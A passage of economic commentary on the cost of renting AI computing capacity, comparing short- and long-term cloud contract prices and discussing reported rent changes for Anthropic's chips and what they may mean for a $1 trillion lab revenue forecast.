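Computing capacity costs much more on short contracts than on long ones. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) finds that the cloud company CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt a year for contracts of three to six months, or $4.60 per kilowatt-hour. Its five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year, or $1.10 to $2.10 per kilowatt-hour. A lab that averages $2.70 in revenue per kilowatt-hour would lose money on short-term capacity unless it used most of that capacity to serve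 customers.

Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion revenue forecast could come true even if rents for computing capacity don't rise as he expects. Cheaper computers would help the labs expand. But falling rents would be a bad sign for the forecast if they meant the labs had more capacity than they could sell.

Something like that may have begun. The letter estimates that SpaceX raised Anthropic's rent by about 60% in October. Parekh reports that by the end of November, Anthropic was returning chips and SpaceX had cut the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. If both changes apply to the same chips, the cut reversed more than three-quarters of the increase.

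Anthropic would have little reason to return chips if it could earn $11 from every extra kilowatt-hour. But it had already told investors that it would replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as new sites opened, so it may only be switching suppliers. If so, its first accounts for 2027 should show computing costs falling relative to revenue while sales keep growing quickly.
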